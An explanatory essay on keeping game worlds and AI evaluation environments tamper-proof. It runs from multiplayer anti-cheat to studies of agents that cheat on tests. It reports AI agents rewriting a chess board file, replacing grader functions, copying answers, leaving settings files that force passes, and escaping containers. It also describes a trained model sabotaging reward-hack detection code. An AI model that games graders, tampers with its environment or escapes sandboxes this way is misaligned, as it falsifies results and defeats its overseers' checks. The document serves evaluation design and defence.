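Suppose a player changes their gold from 100 to 10,000 in their own machine's memory. The checksums no longer match, and the game stops. A more careful cheater could keep an unaltered copy of the state and send checksums computed from that. But if they order a castle that costs 500 gold, the other machines will refuse the order, because their copies still show 100. (Bettner and Terrano's rule was that the machines must check commands both when sending and when receiving them.)

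A mismatch shows that two copies of the game differ, but not who caused the difference or whether anyone cheated. In Age of Empires, a deer that started slightly out of place on one machine would graze along a different path. Minutes later a villager's spear would miss it on that machine, leaving the two machines with different amounts of food. The programmers had to search 50-megabyte logs to find such causes. Gaffer On Games' *What Every Programmer Needs To Know About Game Networking* calls it exceptionally difficult to make a game completely deterministic. But once a game is deterministic, a list of commands is enough to reproduce a whole match, which helps in finding bugs and can serve as evidence of how a result came about.

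### Keeping hidden information off the player's machine

Lockstep protects the state from changes, but it doesn't stop players from reading it. To run the simulation, every machine needs the complete state, including the enemy armies that its player isn't supposed to see. A *map hack* displays those armies without changing the state, so the checksums still match.

Bettner and Terrano describe such leaks as few and fairly easy to fix with later updates. Yan and Randell are more pessimistic, and the design supports their view, because an update can make the data harder to find but can't remove data that the simulation needs.

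An authoritative server can leave out what a player shouldn't know. Riot Games did this in Valorant, a team shooting game, to defeat *wallhacks*, programs that show enemies through walls. Paul Chamberlain, the game's anti-cheat lead, describes a system called Fog of War, in which the server withholds an enemy's position until the player is about to see them. It took him several attempts to decide when that was:

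- His prototype drew a straight line from the player's viewpoint to the centre of each enemy. It missed enemies whose centre was behind a ledge or door frame, so they appeared too late.
- Ten lines to different parts of the enemy worked better, but still missed some cases and took much more computing.
- The next version enlarged the box around each enemy by their velocity multiplied by a look-ahead time slightly longer than the network delay. The server could then send the position just before the enemy came round a corner.
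- The final version also divides the map into small cells and stores in advance which cells can see which others. The server only has to look up two cells in a table.

The first prototype used half of the server's computing time for each update, and the final version uses less than 2 percent.

Fog of War still sends some positions early. If an enemy runs at 5 metres per second and the look-ahead is 100 milliseconds, a wallhack can reveal them about half a metre before they come into view. The table also counts two cells as visible to each other if there is a line of sight between any part of one and any part of the other. These margins are deliberate, because an enemy who appears too late is unfair to honest players. Chamberlain reports that Fog of War drastically reduces the time that enemy positions are available, but doesn't claim that it makes wallhacks useless.

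Withholding information also caused errors in what players saw. If an enemy began defusing a bomb out of a player's sight, the server never sent that player the event. When the player then came round the corner, they saw the enemy standing in a normal pose. The developers had to build a general system to update each client when something came into view.

### What server authority does not stop

Yan and Randell sort cheating into fifteen forms. The table covers the seven most relevant here and splits one of them in two. The last column applies their categories to a game with an authoritative server.

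| Form of cheating | Example | Does server authority stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust, to change state | Editing one's own health | Yes |
| Misplaced trust, to read state | A map hack | Only if the server withholds the data |
| Modified client infrastructure | A graphics driver that makes walls transparent | Only if the server withholds the data |
| Timing | Waiting to see opponents' moves before choosing one | Only if the server holds back moves until all have arrived |
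| Machine intelligence | Asking a chess program for the next move | No |
| Collusion | Two players taking turns to lose, so that both rise in the rankings | No |
| Bug or loophole | Selling an item for more than it cost | No |
| Compromised server | Changing the server's own programs | No |

The bug in the table comes from Habitat, an early online world. Because of a pricing mistake, players could buy an item from a vending machine and sell it to a pawn shop at a profit. Some repeated this until they were millionaires. An authoritative server would not have stopped them, because it would have correctly processed each sale at the wrong price. Yan and Randell point out that the exploit breached none of the four usual goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity), and they add fairness as a fifth.

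*Aimbots*, programs that aim for the player, are not on their list, but the closest category is machine intelligence. An aimbot reads the position of a visible enemy from the client, calculates the angle, and turns the player's view to match. The server can't withhold that position because the client needs it to draw the enemy. The resulting input is a viewing direction and a button press that a very good player might also have sent.

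The server can still look for patterns of cheating in players' actions. *XGuardian* (2026), a detection system for shooting games, relies on the fact that cheaters must send their improved actions to the server to benefit from them. *AntiCheatPT* (2025) applies the same idea to Counter-Strike 2. Its developers trained a neural network on 317 matches with labelled cheaters and 478 matches with no banned players. They concluded that such a system can detect even cheats that run on separate hardware, which software on the player's machine may miss.

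Even a highly accurate cheat detector can wrongly accuse too many honest players to be used for automatic bans. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) cites a system that detected aimbots from mouse and keyboard data with 98.9 percent accuracy. If it were equally accurate for cheaters and honest players, and 100 of 10,000 players cheated, it would catch about 99 cheaters and wrongly accuse about 109 honest players. Longer observation improves detection. In a study of Mario Kart Wii, a score that penalizes both missed cheaters and false alarms rose from 0.77 for single frames to 0.91 for whole races.

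### Anti-cheat software on the player's machine

Client-side anti-cheat software looks for the cheating program instead of its effects. It may compare the game's files with unmodified copies, search memory for known cheats, or stop other programs from writing to the game's memory. The most powerful kind runs as a driver in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every other program.

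Alangari and Alharbi reproduce Lehtonen's ratings of how well different methods resist tampering, on a scale from 1 to 4. Not trusting the client scores 4, a kernel driver 3, disguising the contents of memory 2, and checking files 1. These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but the order makes sense. Every method except the first runs on a machine that the cheater controls. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* describes the user as the attacker, who "will help the attack succeed". Unlike someone with an ordinary virus, who wants the antivirus program to work, a cheater will switch off protections or load their own driver.

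Anti-cheat software makes cheating harder. Alangari and Alharbi describe tests on 11 popular games, in which researchers tried to inject code, attach debugging tools and load hidden drivers. Only Valorant and Fortnite, which both use kernel drivers, consistently blocked or detected most of the attempts. Cheats still sell, and Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, in *Anti-Cheat*, estimated that 80 websites selling them had a combined revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Stronger protection seems to raise the price of cheats, according to Thinkst's *Watching the Watchers*, a summary of a later talk on the same market.

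Riot Games' *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* describes using the methods in that order. The company first built server-controlled movement and Fog of War into the game, then added its kernel driver, Vanguard, to make cheats expensive to develop. As a result, honest players also have to run a program with access to everything on their computer. One evaluation that Alangari and Alharbi cite found that Vanguard and another such driver shared properties with rootkits, a kind of malicious software that hides deep in the operating system.

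Special hardware can make the client more trustworthy. A research system called BlackMirror ran part of the shooting game Quake II in an *enclave*, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't read. The enclave acted as a small part of the server on the player's computer. It held the enemies' positions and released only those the player could see, so standard wallhacks had no hidden enemies to display.

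Developers who test AI agents usually own all the machines involved, so they can run the world where the agent has no access and avoid the weaknesses of client-side software.

### A scoring bug found with a joystick

Even a perfect barrier lets inputs through, and some inputs may trigger an error in the game itself. In *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), agents played Atari games and could act only by choosing joystick movements. The researchers trained them with an evolution strategy. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play, and averaged the changes in the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the best.

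In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes the level by changing the colour of all of them. One agent completed the first level and then began hopping in a way that looked random. The platforms started blinking, the game did not advance to the second level, and the agent gained almost a million points before its time ran out. The researchers could not explain why.

The trick worked in 8 of 30 test games, which differed only in how long the agent waited before its first move. The agent's average score was 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the agents from the other two training runs. Someone who tested the agent on just a few games could easily have missed the bug.

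Another Q*bert agent, like the circling boat in CoastRunners, found a way to keep scoring without exploiting a bug. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy jumped after it and died too. Killing the enemy gave the agent enough points to regain the life it had lost, so it repeated this indefinitely.

### Rewriting a game with its own controller

Players have even used controller inputs alone to make Super Mario World, a 1990 Super Nintendo game, run their own programs. Two features of the game and the console make this possible.

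The game has many types of moving object, each with its own routine. To run an object, the game looks up its type number in a table of memory addresses, and the processor jumps to the address where that type's routine starts. Suppose the table has 200 entries and a glitch creates an object of type 210. If the game doesn't check the number, it reads past the end of the table (an *out-of-bounds read*) and treats the data there as the address of a routine.

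The console also cannot mark parts of its memory as data that it must never run. Instructions and data are both numbers, so if the processor jumps to a list of object positions, it will try to run them as instructions.

Masterjun (2014), in *Submission #4156*, combined the two. He moved objects to chosen positions so that the numbers recording those positions would work as instructions, then used a glitch to create an object that the finished game never uses. The faulty lookup sent the processor to the numbers he had arranged, and from there to where the console records button presses, which the processor then ran as a program.

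He had prepared the inputs in advance, and a machine fed them to a real console at a public event. Each controller supplies 16 bits (two bytes) per read. With eight controllers read three times per frame, he could enter 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 bytes per frame, or nearly 2,900 bytes a second. TASVideos (2014), the site that published the run, describes the result as simple games programmed inside Super Mario World. Hackaday's *Hacking Flappy Bird by Playing Mario* (2016) reports that a player called SethBling entered a version of the game Flappy Bird by hand rather than by machine.

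In *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), a player used similar methods to replace the game's music, graphics, text and main loop while the game was running. He began without understanding some basic parts of the technique and learned them along the way with help from ChatGPT.

A crate label could cause this kind of takeover in the simulated warehouse, but a controller is a much narrower channel than text. Although that limits what an agent can send in one step, the agent can still build up effects over many steps, because each input changes the state that the next one acts on. An Atari joystick with its button allows 18 inputs, so there are about 3.6 trillion possible sequences of ten inputs. Nobody can test them all, but training will lead an agent to repeat any it finds that raise the score.

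A server can have the same kinds of error. Yan and Randell mention a cheat in the game Firestorm that used a *buffer overflow* to disconnect all the players. In a buffer overflow, a program receives more data than it has reserved space for and writes the excess over whatever comes next in memory. Many modern programming languages prevent both overflows and the faulty lookup by checking every position before they read or write, and modern processors can refuse to run memory marked as data. These protections would have blocked Masterjun's route into Super Mario World, but they would not have corrected the prices in Habitat. It is unclear whether they would have prevented the Q*bert bug, because Chrabaszcz and his colleagues never found its cause.

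## Agents that change the world's files and memory directly

To rewrite Super Mario World, a player first had to find a bug that a controller could trigger. An agent with a command line often doesn't need a bug, because it already has permission to edit the files that store the world state. In the best-known case, language models told to beat a chess program tried to win by editing the game.

### A chess board in a text file

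Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the experiment in 2025 in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told each model to play Black and win against a "powerful chess engine", entering its moves through a script. The engine was Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player. Each model used a command line in a container, and its working directory held the script and the game state, including a text file with the board position. Stockfish and the harness were in other folders of the same container.

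The script was the transition rule of this chess world. It took a move, updated the board and returned Stockfish's reply. Between moves, however, the position was a line of text that any command could overwrite.

In one run, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that a standard game might not be enough to win, and noted that Stockfish would resign if it evaluated its position as the equivalent of five pawns behind. The model then replaced the line of text that recorded the board with a position in which White had only a king and Black had a king and a queen. Stockfish, which was working properly, evaluated the false position and resigned. This was a direct write, because no legal moves had led to that position.

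In other runs, some models replaced Stockfish with an opponent that was easier to beat. Others started a second copy of Stockfish and played the moves it suggested, without tampering with the game's state. This is an old way to cheat at chess, and an authoritative server can't stop it.

Bondarenko and colleagues counted all of these as hacking. By that count, o1-preview tried to hack in 36 percent of 123 runs, while o3, a later OpenAI model, tried in 88 percent and never won a game fairly. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, made no attempts, but o3-mini often failed to operate the script at all, so its lack of attempts is weak evidence of restraint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason at length before they act, played normally until the researchers added lines to the prompt about the engine's exceptional strength, after which both hacked consistently.

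### Whether the models broke a rule

One objection is that nobody told the models to leave the files alone. The prompt gave them a command line, a suggestion to look around, and the goal of winning. One model correctly wrote during a run that there were "no explicit restrictions against modifying files", although the prompt did include an instruction to play by submitting moves.

The researchers tested changed prompts, which is the closest the paper comes to answering this objection. When they stopped calling the engine powerful, o3 hacked less often but didn't stop. When they removed the suggestion to look around, o3 focused less on the scoring script and ran its own copy of Stockfish twice as often. These results make it unlikely that one phrase in the prompt caused the behaviour, but they don't answer the objection, because none of the prompts ruled out editing the files.

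A later experiment, reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), did set a limit. Hoang first told GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, that the test would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, and Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further games. Five games is a small sample, and using an engine is milder than rewriting the board, but the result suggests that much of this behaviour depends on how the model interprets the task's limits.

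The objection weakens any claim that the models knowingly broke rules, but it doesn't make the score valid, because a win on an edited board doesn't measure chess ability, whoever is to blame. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviews AI tests, it judges cheating by what the evaluator intended rather than by what the model understood.

### Four routes to the score

The chess models used two of the four main ways an agent can alter a world or its grader. Coding tasks make the other two possible, because the agent's answer is a program that somebody has to run.

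A grader written in Python may load the agent's code into its own process. The two then share memory, and Python lets any code in a process replace functions that the rest uses. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, describes several cases with o3. In one, the model returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so the grader's comparison with the right answer always succeeded. In another, it replaced the grader's scoring function with one that reported success on every problem.

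The chess position and the warehouse's delivery count are examples of shared files. Tests, expected answers and saved scores are equally exposed if they are stored on the disk where the agent works.

A simulated world often depends on other programs, such as a chess engine, a clock or a test runner. An agent that can replace one of these with its own version can change what happens in the world without editing its state. When a model replaced the chess engine Stockfish with a weaker opponent, the game script still processed every move correctly.

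A grader can be out of the agent's reach and still rely on results reported by a program inside the agent's container. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project, then restores the official test files and runs the project's tests in a container that includes the agent's changes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can still leave behind a nine-line settings file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass.

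Copying someone else's correct answer is different from altering the grader, which can get an agent credit for no answer at all. The same security gap often permits both. METR once asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The model's code searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and copied it. The code also altered the grader by switching off the mechanism that made it wait for the chip to finish, so the measured time was close to zero.

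### Flaws in ten benchmarks

To find out how many benchmarks have such openings, Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier incidents, sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, and built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for them. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then searches for flaws of each class, then writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

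The last column of this table applies the distinction between copying and altering to their classes:

| Flaw class | What is wrong | What it mainly permits |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment or a process | Altering |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Copying |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplies | Altering |
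| Prompt injection | Text in an answer can influence the language model that marks it | Misleading the grader |
| Weak string matching | Certain words earn marks without a correct answer | Misleading the grader |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | Misleading the grader |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent can influence | Altering |
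| Excessive permissions | The agent has network access or administrator rights it doesn't need | Either, combined with another flaw |

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which collects quite different kinds of task, the exploit worked on fewer than 90 percent of tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Isolation failures were among the less common flaws, but together with trust in untrusted output they accounted for the largest number of successful exploits, because one such flaw can expose every task.

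These results show what a determined agent could do to the ten benchmarks. They aren't evidence that the published scores are false, because most models don't look for the most general exploit during a test.

### Which benchmarks a patch could repair

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits stopped working on almost all of them. But when BenchJack ran new attacks on the patched versions, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena (which tests web browsing) and OSWorld (which tests desktop computer use).

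The researchers alternated attacks and patches on these four benchmarks for three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit on those two, but a stronger attacker might.

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their basic design. If the agent and the grader share an environment, a patch can block the last exploit, but the agent can still write to everything else the grader relies on. The benchmarks that could be repaired tended to have stronger isolation, graders that always give the same score for the same result, and strict formats for the data they read.

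Whether a patch works depends on more than the class of flaw. BenchJack exploited SWE-bench Pro through an isolation failure and misplaced trust. Both classes were hard to repair elsewhere, but three rounds of patching fixed most of the problem in SWE-bench Pro.

### How often o3 cheated

Models sometimes use these openings without being asked to, but the measured rates vary enormously. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated in at least 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, including every run of one task. Wang and colleagues cite only the higher rate, as if it covered METR's tests in general.

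METR suggests that the model cheated on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function and see what to attack. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder. METR counted altered graders and copied answers together, and its counts are probably too low, since each of its two methods of finding cases missed some that the other caught.

METR's study also bears on the excuse that could be made for the chess models. After o3 had planned to fake the fast routine for the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, or to solve the problem the intended way. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR knows of only one comparable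 case among the people who attempted its tasks, even though they could earn money for high scores.

### What the government logs contained

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of old test logs from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. They used an AI tool to find suspicious runs, and people confirmed each success. Unlike METR, they counted copying separately. Copying led to successful solutions in 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and 0.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

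The other category, "grader gaming", accounted for 0.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8 percent on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a particular security flaw. All these figures are lower bounds.

In CAISI's examples of grader gaming, the grader ran correctly, without tampering, but tested for the wrong thing. On CVE-Bench, agents flooded the server with data until it crashed, and the grader counted this as proof that they had used the intended flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini disabled a failing check in the program it was meant to repair.

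Five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, each on only one or two of the 498 tasks. o4-mini made the most edits, eight by CAISI's count. None of these edits worked, because the benchmark restores the test files before grading. It doesn't protect the settings file that Wang and colleagues used against it. Some agents on CVE-Bench weakened the security of a local copy of the server's code, which had no effect on the target because it was on another machine.

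### The 22-model study

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger number. The researchers gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench and tools for searching the web, then audited every run. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, 21 of the models cheated at least once, and 37.1 percent of all passes involved cheating. The researchers then repeated the tests with two stricter prompts. In one, they told the models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution, and in the other they listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

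| | No rule | Rule | List and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat (%) | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Passes that involved cheating (%) | 37.1 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks solved without cheating (%) | 26.1 | 36.0 | 34.4 |
| Attempts that used the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that searched the test's own files | 15 | 29 | 20 |

Nearly all of this was copying. Of the 167 attempts without a rule, 161 involved looking for published solutions on the web. The rest, which the researchers call infrastructure probing, consisted of reading answer files, settings and similar data in the agent's own container. The study had no category for changing the state of a puzzle or its grader, so the 37.1 percent doesn't measure direct writes.

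The first column also has the same weakness as the chess study, because the prompt did not forbid the models to use their search tools. Part of the drop in the other columns must come from models that followed a rule once they were given one. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2 percent of tasks without a rule and on none under the strictest prompt. Encouragingly, honest solutions became more common, probably because models that would have looked up the answer tried the puzzle instead.

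Some models broke the rules knowingly. Eight still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule before ignoring it. Seven models that hadn't searched the test's files before began to do so under that prompt. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so small differences for a single model may be due to chance.

These prompts worked far better than METR's did on o3. This may be because newer models are more obedient, or because models give up searching the web for answers more readily than they give up an exploit they have already seen in the grader's code. The two studies differ in the models, the tasks and the kind of cheating, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

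### Newer counts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also monitored models during tests of their hacking ability. Every model it checked tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1 percent. That figure includes web searches, attempts to get the answer out of the testing software, and attacks on systems that weren't the target.

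In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model then ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because AISI had built those systems securely.

Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated. AISI attributes the differences in cheating rates largely to how developers train each model.

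The most recent figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across its 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These scores also combine several kinds of behaviour. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The agent used a permitted command that had a real effect, and the simulation remained accurate. A developer can use the tracker to compare how far models can be trusted with a task, but not to estimate how often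 one would rewrite its own score.

No large study has counted direct writes separately. Automatic judges and human reviewers also miss cases, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants flaws that let a program detect when an agent uses them. Smaller-scale evidence consistently shows that models attempt direct writes, and do so more often when the grader is plainly visible.

### What training in an open world teaches

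Cheating makes a test result inaccurate, and in training it also changes the model. If overwriting a file earns full reward, the next version will be more inclined to overwrite files. METR points out that o3 was not rewarded for its scores in METR's tests, and takes the cheating there as a sign of habits o3 had learned in training.

In 2020, before language models had command lines, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab to study this. In its simulated 3D world, the positions of blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. Ordinary reinforcement learning had no defence against this, because an agent that happened to push a block in a way that raised its reward would learn to do it again.

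The same group proposed a remedy called decoupled approval. The program independently draws two actions, one for the agent to carry out and one for a supervisor to rate. If the agent pushes the blocks, the inflated rating goes to the action the supervisor was asked about, which is usually a different one, so pushing blocks gains no advantage over other actions. The supervisor must be able to judge an action without seeing its result, which is easier for a step in a 3D room than for a thousand lines of code.

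REALab showed how an agent could learn to tamper with its own feedback. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a language model learns when it learns to do this. They taught a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, mostly by adding documents about them to its training data, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One of the cheats was to end the program with a success signal before any test had run.

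At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour worsened on every measure of misalignment the researchers used, although nothing in the training had rewarded that. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and pretended to share its developers' values. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs.

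The researchers chose the vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, so the experiment shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training. Even so, it shows that leaving a world open to tampering risks more than a few inflated scores.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that helped. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to make safety training more varied, because training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when it worked as an agent. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared, probably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. However, inoculation doesn't protect the simulated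 world. The model can still tamper with the files and get false scores, and it becomes no better at the real task.

METR warns against relying on penalties for cheats that a monitor catches, because the cheats it misses still earn a reward and the model may learn to hide its cheating. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code and then fix it, so that no agent is rewarded for exploiting it.

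### Spread from one agent to another

An agent can also learn to cheat without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

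Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had turned it down. Agents could still learn the method from the record, whatever its label.

The effect persisted when Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

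A shared record is part of the world state, and every agent that reads it sees whatever the others have written. Developers running many agents in one world would therefore do better to keep a detected cheat out of the record than to mark it as rejected and leave it for other agents to read.

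## Running the agent, the world and the grader separately

The chess models could rewrite the board because their command line, the game script and the board were all in one container. Shared computers raised the same problem decades earlier, when people who didn't trust one another ran programs on a single machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a solution called a *reference monitor*, a part of the system that decides whether a program may read or change a piece of data. It has to meet three requirements:

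- It checks every access, so no program can go around it.
- The programs it checks cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

In the warehouse, `step` may meet none of these requirements, although it looks like a reference monitor. An agent that can run Python in the simulator's process can bypass `step` or replace it with its own version, and a physics engine is far too large to verify.

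A developer can keep the monitor small by putting a short program in front of the simulator. The program accepts only four push commands and the use of the key, and someone could read all of it in an hour. It protects the count even if the physics engine has bugs, but it can't stop a bug from letting a crate through the locked door. Whether the agent can alter or avoid the program depends on where the program and the simulator run.

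### Five levels of separation

Each row of this table adds to the protection in the row above.

| Where the simulator runs | Direct writes this stops | What the developer has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | None, if the agent can run code | That the agent's actions are too simple to carry code | None |
| Under another user account | Edits to the simulator's files and memory | Every file permission, and the operating-system kernel | A message between processes at each step |
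| In another container | Edits to shared tools, settings and temporary files | The kernel and the container's configuration | Disk space and start-up time |
| In another virtual machine | Writes made by breaking into the agent's kernel | The software that runs the virtual machines | Memory for a second operating system |
| On another computer | Writes made by breaking out of the agent's virtual machine | The service that receives actions, and the network rules | A second computer and network delay |

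When the simulator and the agent have separate user accounts, the simulator owns the file that holds the count, and the operating system blocks the agent from changing it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's Task Standard, a format for agent tests, separates the agent from the scoring code this way within one container. The protection fails if the developer forgets to restrict a file that matters, or if the agent has administrator rights, which it needs to install software for many command-line tasks.

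With separate containers, the agent can't open the count file because the file isn't in its container. But both containers use the same kernel. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal hacking tests exploited a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container, and gained full control of the machine running it.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that breaks into that kernel would also have to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines to reach the simulator. That is harder, but Houlamy and colleagues note that AI agents have found new bugs in such software too.

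An agent can reach a simulator on another computer only through the network, but that can be enough for an attack. The OpenAI agents also got past network controls through flaws in Artifactory, a server they were allowed to download software packages from. They then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks.

None of these levels prevents the takeover through a crate label, because the label's code runs on the simulator's computer no matter where the agent runs. Putting the grader on a third computer would protect its code and answers, but the count it receives from the simulator could still be false.

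### Who can reset an OpenEnv world

OpenEnv runs a world as a server, usually in a container. OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* lists the addresses where the server accepts requests. Simulation mode, the default, is meant for training and testing, while production mode offers the tools as a live service.

| Address | Use | Simulation mode | Production mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/reset`, `/step`, `/state` | Controlling the episode | Open | Absent |
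| `/ws` | The training software's connection, with the same controls | Open | Open |
| `/mcp` | The agent's tools | Open | Open |

The project's design proposals clearly rule out giving agents the simulation controls. In November 2025, a contributor with the username Darktex (2025) proposed one protocol for simulation control and another for the agent's tools, with the control layer removed in production. Automated reviews of a later proposal cite "Agents cannot reset" as one of OpenEnv's fixed rules. The diagram in OpenEnv's *Concepts* shows "Your Agent" calling `step`, `reset` and `state`, but "agent" there seems to mean the whole client program, including the training loop around the model.

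Operators have to enforce the rule themselves. An agent that has only tools can't call `reset`, but one whose commands can open a network connection to the server may be able to reach every address in the table. Production mode only partly solves this because it leaves `/ws` open. OpenEnv tells operators to limit access to `/ws` with network restrictions, a login check or a gateway.

If an agent could control its simulator, its scores would be meaningless. Suppose a robot completes a delivery task in 10 percent of episodes. If it could reset whenever it was failing, and only the last attempt counted, it would succeed within 20 attempts 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Training would also reward reckless behaviour, because the robot could undo damage such as a crushed crate by resetting, which it couldn't do in a real warehouse.

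An agent could benefit without disturbing its own episode. OpenEnv gives each `/ws` connection its own copy of the world, so an agent that opened a second connection could rehearse a plan there, see the reward, and repeat the plan in its own episode. It could also use the `state` command to learn facts that its observations leave out, such as what is behind a locked door.

The tool endpoint also needs protection during training. According to OpenEnv, a call sent straight to `/mcp` instead of through `step` skips the reward calculation, the step count and the check for whether the episode is over. It is safest if only the harness connects to the server and the agent passes its tool calls to the harness.

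Answers can also leak through the client program. A proposal by burtenshaw (2026) would attach a dataset of tasks to a world. Automated reviews of the proposal warned that the dataset would be a public attribute of the client's world object, so an agent with access to that object could read the correct answers. They also objected that each `step` would move on to the next task, giving the agent some control over task selection.

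OpenEnv's *Agentic Execution Environments* calls the project experimental, so these details may change.

### Where Inspect and Harbor run the grader

Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs each attempt in its own sandbox and runs the scoring code outside it, so the agent can't edit that code. This works well when the answer is a word or a number, but if the answer is a program, the scorer has to run it. Houlamy and colleagues found that the scorer typically does this in the sandbox where the agent worked. The agent may have replaced tools there or left a process running, so a correct scorer can receive a false result.

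Harbor, a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench, calls its grader a *verifier* and offers two arrangements. In one, a shared verifier runs in the agent's sandbox after the agent has finished. Terminal-Bench 2.0 works this way, which lets an agent set up an attack that takes effect during grading. The agent replaces a download utility before it finishes. When the test setup later uses that utility to fetch the test runner, it gets a modified runner that reports success.

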